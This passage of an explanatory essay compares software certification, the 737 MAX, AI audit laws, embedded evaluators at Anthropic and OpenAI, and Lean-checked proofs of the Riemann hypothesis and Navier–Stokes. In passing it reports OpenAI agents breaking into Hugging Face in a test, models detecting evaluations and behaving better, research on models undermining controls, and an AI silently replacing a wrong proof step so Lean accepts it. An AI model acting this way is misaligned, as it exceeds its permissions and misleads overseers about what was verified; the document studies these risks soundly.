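Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, later wrote an article called *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. She argued that engineers were putting software to dangerous uses before they understood how it failed, as they had done with steam engines.

Software is harder to approve by testing than a boiler is. A boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch will also hold at 100 that day, so a single test covers every lower pressure. A program can give the right answer for 99 and 101 and still fail at 100.

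Engineers can instead run the program for a long time and count its failures. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

As with an auditor's error-free sample, 95 per cent confidence requires T to be about 3/λ. The American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 342,000 years. A thousand machines running at once would need 342 years. If the program fails even once, the test has to last about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start the test again.

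In 1993 Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also examined *reliability growth models*, which project future failures from past ones. If the time between failures has grown from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000 as programmers removed faults, such a model estimates the length of the next gap. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require excessive testing. To reach a billion hours, the trend would have to continue over a period a million times longer than any gap yet observed.

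Testing can support weaker claims. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which 30 machines can complete in six weeks. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) found that none of the three approaches he considered could support claims of extremely low failure rates, and his advice was "simply to give them up".

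### DO-178C and the development process

A regulator still has to decide whether a new airliner may fly. For software, American and European regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. It requires evidence about how people developed the software rather than a measured failure rate.

The standard has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, and 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor. The objectives include tracing the code back to written requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

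Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should sound an alarm if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: low with the wheels up (alarm), low with the wheels down (no alarm) and high with the wheels up (no alarm). If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the alarm will sound in all three, and the mistake will be obvious. But if 500 feet was the wrong height to specify, the program will still pass.

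The main objection to DO-178C is that nobody knows what failure rate follows from meeting its 71 objectives. A team that reviews its code carefully will probably produce fewer faults than one that doesn't, but a regulator cannot tell from the standard how many remain. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) makes a subtler criticism, that a developer who merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk by measuring reliability. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, showed that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to make measurement an explicit objective.

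### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. The law allows it to delegate this work, and a unit of Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. They knew the aircraft better than an outsider could, but Boeing paid their salaries.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed. The software had done what its specification required, so testing it against that specification would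 not have exposed the danger.

During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and had extended the system from high speed to low speed as well. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know about the low-speed version until after the first crash, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

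The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, appeared in October 2019, after the two crashes had killed 346 people. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the panel found the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

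Delegation had therefore failed both because the people with authority to approve the system worked for a company that wanted the aircraft finished and because the FAA lacked the complete information it needed to check their decisions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, by the committee's Democratic majority staff, covers both the FAA's delegation and the competitive pressure on Boeing. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as in effect auditing its own design. The review panel also wanted aircraft to depend less on pilots to intervene when automation fails.

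In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including later changes to them. The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating the approval of a critical new feature. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would still have lacked the staff to do all the work itself.

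### Audit rules for AI developers

Outsiders have mostly tested AI models as finished products, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses important risks. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in the answer because it is one of the groups that would do the extra work, but its reasons are good. A model can do harm long before release, while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an internal test. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors its models properly, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

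Apollo's remaining reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is a serious problem for product testing. If a model completed 3 million trials without a dangerous act, the arithmetic used for aircraft software would give 95 per cent confidence that it commits one in fewer than one trial in a million. A company with enough computers could run that many. But the result would be weak evidence about real use if the model, unlike a boiler, can detect a trial and behaves better when it does.

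Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Cooley (2026), another law firm, explains that the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The firm regards the audits as a significant change from letting companies report on their own compliance.

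The auditor mainly checks a process. Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audit covers whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to meet them. A developer with a vague framework could pass by following it faithfully. Michael Power criticised this kind of audit.

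The law has some safeguards that the steamboat law of 1838 lacked. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results. According to a guide to the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

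California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but neither requires the audit (DLA Piper, 2026). A California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report an auditor's misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who had done an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditor, but it would not require developers to be audited.

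The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump described it as "morally binding".

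In early December the White House announced deadlines for parts of this. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check.

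### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. The job of these *embedded evaluators* resembles that of the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News'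 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows some of what deep access can reveal. For about 11 weeks up to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review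 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only Anthropic's public report would have had great difficulty reaching that view.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this project, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would harm the company commercially and could show others how to go faster. The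 second concern is a real difficulty with AI. It hardly arose with boilers, because publishing how iron fails did not make anyone's boiler more dangerous. McCandlish also said that the project was separate from the new embedded arrangement, whose narrower redaction rules should let others read more.

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a defined project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests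 for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Critics argue that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge. He also quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what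 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

### Boilers, aircraft and AI compared

The AI arrangements differ from the older ones, and from each other, in what the checker can see, who the checker depends on, what standard applies and who can stop the product from being used.

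| | Access | Independence | Agreed standard | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steamboat inspectors, 1852** | Hull and boiler | Federal officials | Pressure test set by law | Could refuse a certificate |
| **Boiler insurers, from 1866** | Boiler, on regular visits | Paid by the owner, but liable for explosions | Own rules, later the ASME code | Could refuse insurance |
| **FAA and the 737 MAX** | Wide in law, incomplete in practice | Much work delegated to Boeing staff | Detailed federal rules | Could refuse approval or ground the aircraft |
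| **Illinois audits, from 2028** | Set by law | No financial interest in the developer | The law and the developer's own framework | Fines only, through the attorney general |
| **White House accord** | Left to each company | Company hires the auditor | Internal standards due January 2027 | Left to each company |
| **METR inside Anthropic** | Close to an employee's | Takes no payment | None yet | None, but can publish |
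| **Assessors inside OpenAI** | Limited to each project | Varies | None yet | None, but can publish within limits |

METR may be better placed to get information at Anthropic than the FAA was with MCAS. The FAA had the legal right to ask for anything, but that right was of limited use because its staff didn't know what to ask for. Evaluators who work in the company's building and talk to its engineers are more likely to hear of a late change, though that depends on whether employees feel free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. The 2020 aviation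 law bars companies from interfering with employees who do the FAA's checking, but the voluntary AI arrangements give employees no such legal protection.

Evaluators vary widely in their independence from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic does pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Boiler owners paid Hartford too, but Hartford lost money when it missed a crack, whereas an AI evaluator that misses a danger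 mainly risks its reputation.

The lack of an agreed standard is harder to fix, because AI has no equivalent of the boiler formula. Two inspectors using the ASME code could settle a disagreement with a ruler and some arithmetic. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether models had crossed a threshold, both had the same internal data and considerable uncertainty about what it meant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. The claims Apollo will test at OpenAI include one that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. This gives the evaluators a specification to check against, although the company still has a large say in which claims they test.

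The steamboat inspectors of 1852 could keep a boat at the dock. The FAA had the same power over the MAX and grounded it in March 2019, after the second crash. None of the new arrangements for AI gives an outside checker the power to stop a release. If an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could publish that view within the agreed limits, but the company would decide what to do.

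## Proofs that a machine can check

Steamboat inspectors needed access to the boiler, and METR needs access to Anthropic's staff and systems. But people can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about who or what produced it, if it contains every step and each step follows from earlier ones by agreed rules. Published proofs seldom contain every step, because mathematicians leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in, so checking has meant having a few experts read the paper. A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, in which people or AI systems write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check all of it.

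### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that none of them can occur in it. In each case one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend that colouring to the original, so the original would not need five. The computer ran for more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could have repeated its work by hand.

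Thomas Tymoczko, a philosopher at Smith College, objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in his 1979 article "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He held that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and be convinced. Nobody had surveyed the four-color proof. Mathematicians accepted it partly because they believed that a computer had run correctly, and Tymoczko thought this made it more like an experiment than a proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way. Later he says that a proof is too long to write down but that he has verified it himself, and his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko saw no logical difference between that and an appeal to a computer.

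Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way for people to check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. If Teller is right, another way of checking would do just as well, but in 1976 there wasn't a very good one. Appel and Haken had written their program for a single purpose, and few people had examined it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research, completed a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, in a proof assistant called Coq. Instead of trusting Appel and Haken's program, readers now had to trust the small part of Coq that checks inferences, which other mathematicians had already used on many unrelated proofs.

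### Referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of argument and about 3 gigabytes of programs and data. A leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, appointed twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

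Hales wanted more than that, so in 2003 he began a project to *formalise* the proof, which means translating it into the language of a proof assistant. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he first announced the proof.

For decades, writing proofs that a machine can check seemed out of reach for ordinary mathematics. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes three computer scientists who wrote in 1979 that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". Bernstein's own case studies support the view that the effort is now often manageable for authors. The work was still slow for people. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising one textbook page takes several days or even weeks. At a week a page, a 166-page paper would take one person more than three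 years.

One earlier case showed that people could verify a proof they did not fully understand. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, publicly asked for help checking a theorem he thought might be his most important. "Better be sure it's correct," he wrote (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Johan Commelin led a team that formalised the proof in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. According to Lean (2026), a presentation by the program's developers, the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean to keep track of what remained to be proved.

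### How Lean checks a proof

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes the *statement*: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. The author must also define "even", for example by saying that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k.

Next comes the *proof*. Since a and b are even, there are numbers k and m with a = k + k and b = m + m. The author proposes k + m as the number that shows a + b to be even. It remains to show that

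(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

This follows from rules of addition already in Lean's library. The author does not have to name them, because Lean has *tactics*, small programs that search for the missing steps. An AI system can also write the proof. Neither the tactics nor the AI has to be reliable, because Lean turns whatever they produce into a complete record of inferences and checks it.

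A fairly small program in Lean, called the *kernel*, does the testing. It treats each statement as a kind of object, called a type, and each proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" works like a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. When the record applies this function to something, the kernel checks that it is a proof of P. If it is a proof of a slightly different statement, the types don't match and the kernel rejects it. The kernel repeats the same few kinds of comparison as often as necessary, without using any knowledge of even numbers.

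Every proof starts from *axioms*, statements that people accept without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a user can have it list all the axioms behind a theorem. The list would reveal, for example, that an author had added "the Riemann hypothesis is true" as an axiom and then proved the hypothesis in one line. It also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", a keyword that lets authors leave a step unfinished while they work on something else.

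An author can still mislead people about what the theorem is. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove that instead. An author can even redefine the whole numbers. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a tool called comparator for risky cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file. According to the tool's instructions, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, comparator builds both this file and the proof file in an isolated environment, so that malicious code in the proof cannot interfere. It confirms that the two files use the same statement and definitions and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

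Lean can also export the record of inferences so that other programs can check it, which helps because the official kernel might contain a mistake. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents the first complete alternative checker for the current version of Lean. This checker runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

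The best test so far of this approach came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and many consider the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

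The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is always less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π once x exceeds 2,657, which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. A proof guarantees such a limit even when x is too large for anyone to count the primes below it.

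Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

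He released the proof only in Lean, without a paper, as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. Alpöge wrote that a version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. That figure may not be reliable, because IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it.

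### Four criteria, met in a day

On 21 November, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its library certified the proof as correct. They applied four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, which had appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct.
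2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in the statement.
4. The proof is valid.

The statement came from Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib, and experts in both Lean and number theory have examined it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. A number theorist can read the statement in a minute, but its meaning also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who documented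 the checks, also examined whether the result yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, HeadTopics reports. Those derivations would probably fail if the definition were wrong.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file. The export has about 3,500 bytes for each line of the original code, presumably because it spells out steps that the tactics left implicit. Unlike two people calculating by hand, machines that run the same code should agree on every byte, so any difference would have suggested a fault or tampering.

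For the third criterion, members of the community wrote a file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalised version for a wider family of functions, and Sutherland's checks included statements related to it.

Several programs checked the proof itself, including Lean's official kernel and independent checkers written in other programming languages. HeadTopics gives times of about 27 minutes 42 seconds for a checker called nanoda and 3 minutes 15 seconds for one called con-leche. These second-hand figures are surprisingly short. Lean's test results page *Checker "kiota"* lists another checker as taking 36.8 minutes on Mathlib alone, so the hardware or the method must have been very different. Other checks took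 longer. ENTER.CO reports that two further runs of the official kernel had not finished by 22 November, although the kernel had by then accepted every file separately. Lean4Lean also accepted every file, after Sutherland raised the step limit for five of them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

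Checking clearly kept pace with capability here. A complete formal proof of the four-colour theorem arrived 29 years after Appel and Haken's announcement, but this certificate took a day. That was possible because people had already spent years building Lean, Mathlib and the checkers, and had agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof. A 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, was much slower to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, and that mathematicians were still working through it afterwards. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the draft was unfinished, but a finished one would also have needed months of reading.

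The check also made trust in Anthropic unnecessary. The company's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, and Alpöge himself called the timing "horrible". This would have been a good reason for suspicion if the result had rested on the company's word, but it hardly mattered because anyone could download the files and run a checker. Claude's proof came with all of its steps, so readers didn't have to accept it on authority the way Tymoczko's Martians had to believe Simon.

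### What nobody understands yet

Alpöge admitted in a footnote to his announcement that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the proof that Claude worked out, Hindustan Times reports. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names one gap in his knowledge, the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetrical functions. Alpöge intends to study the argument and write it up properly.

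The mathematician Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers University, says that someone reading a proof normally decides whether to believe each line and at the end should understand why the theorem is true. The computer, which Kontorovich calls "way pickier than I am", has now checked each line, but Kontorovich still has to work to understand the proof.

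People disagree about how much this matters. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to a helicopter flight to the top of Everest, which would be impressive technology but not mountaineering. She has a strong point if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand things. But people can also learn from a correct proof, just as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero by starting with moves they knew to be strong but could not explain. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he expects others to simplify the proof greatly, perhaps very soon. Mathematicians can also now remove the condition from the many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", even if they don't understand the proof.

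The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in December that its rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. According to Techno-Science, the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. So an award could not come before late 2028, even if the Lean files count as a publication. The wait and general acceptance have little bearing on whether the checkers were right. These rules made sense when a proof could be verified only by many people reading it over several years.

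Specialists understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before a machine checked it. The theorem states that for n greater than 2 no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, has led a project to formalise the proof since 2024, with a five-year grant. In August 2026 Claude agents formalised it in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean in the finished proof. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It did show that AI agents could formalise a very large body of work in less than two weeks, whereas Hales and his collaborators had needed eleven years for theirs.

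### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Alpöge had no written proof to compare with his Lean code. OpenAI published both a written proof and Lean code on 8 September 2026, when it announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The paper is 166 pages long, and the Lean code compiled as expected. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported that few mathematicians doubted the result but several found the paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

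It is natural to assume that the Lean code at least verifies the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why it may not, and start with a small example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is wrong, as one can see by putting in x = 0, where p is 1 and the product is −1. The claim about the factors is wrong as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is

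p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

and here neither factor can be negative when x is at least −1. When they asked the chatbot to put the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced code that compiled. The theorem is true and Lean verified it, but the written proof is as wrong as before. Anyone who took the successful check as approval of the written argument would have been misled.

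An AI system whose only goal is code that compiles has good reason to replace a wrong step in a written proof. It uses the proof as a guide and makes changes until Lean accepts the result, and replacing the step is often the quickest way to get there.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. For an estimate that bounds a function's derivatives in terms of those of another function, the paper claims that four extra derivatives are enough, but the Lean version uses five. Both arguments add up terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k, and a sum of terms like 1/(1 + |k|)^s is finite only if s is more than 2. The calculation uses up one of the extra derivatives, so four leave s = 3, which is enough, and five leave s = 4. The paper's claim therefore looks sound, but Lean did not verify it, and a mathematician who needs the four-derivative version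 for another problem cannot cite the code to support it. In a second case, an estimate of the effect of pressure, the paper and the code reach different bounds by substantially different routes.

They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would strengthen the case for the theorem, but the paper would lack the assurance that readers thought it had. The paper also needs ordinary refereeing, because people learn from it and are likely to reuse its intermediate results.

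Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and no computer can solve it. The result rules out a method that works for every mathematical text, because resolving an ambiguity can depend on a question that no program can answer. People can still compare a particular paper with a particular formal proof, just as programmers can still see that a given program stops. GPT-6 pointed out each of the two differences in less than four minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

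### A flaw in Lean, and why several checkers help

Lean is a program and can have faults. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Two parts of Lean could give different answers to the same calculation. This produced a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, and Trail of Bits used it to write a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. The fault was not in the kernel. The false proof also depended on an extra axiom, so anyone who had compared its axioms with the three standard ones would have noticed.

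Faults like this matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person's honest mistake is unlikely to be exactly the one that the checker misses. But an AI system that makes millions of attempts, and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one, might find that error without anyone intending it.

Using several checkers reduces the danger, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a fault in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, since the versions are in different programming languages. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs are a reason for some caution, because programmers who had never met still made correlated errors. All the checkers also follow the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules would affect every one. Two of those used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron,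 address this risk. Each offers a stronger check than any doctor, auditor or aircraft engineer has, because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

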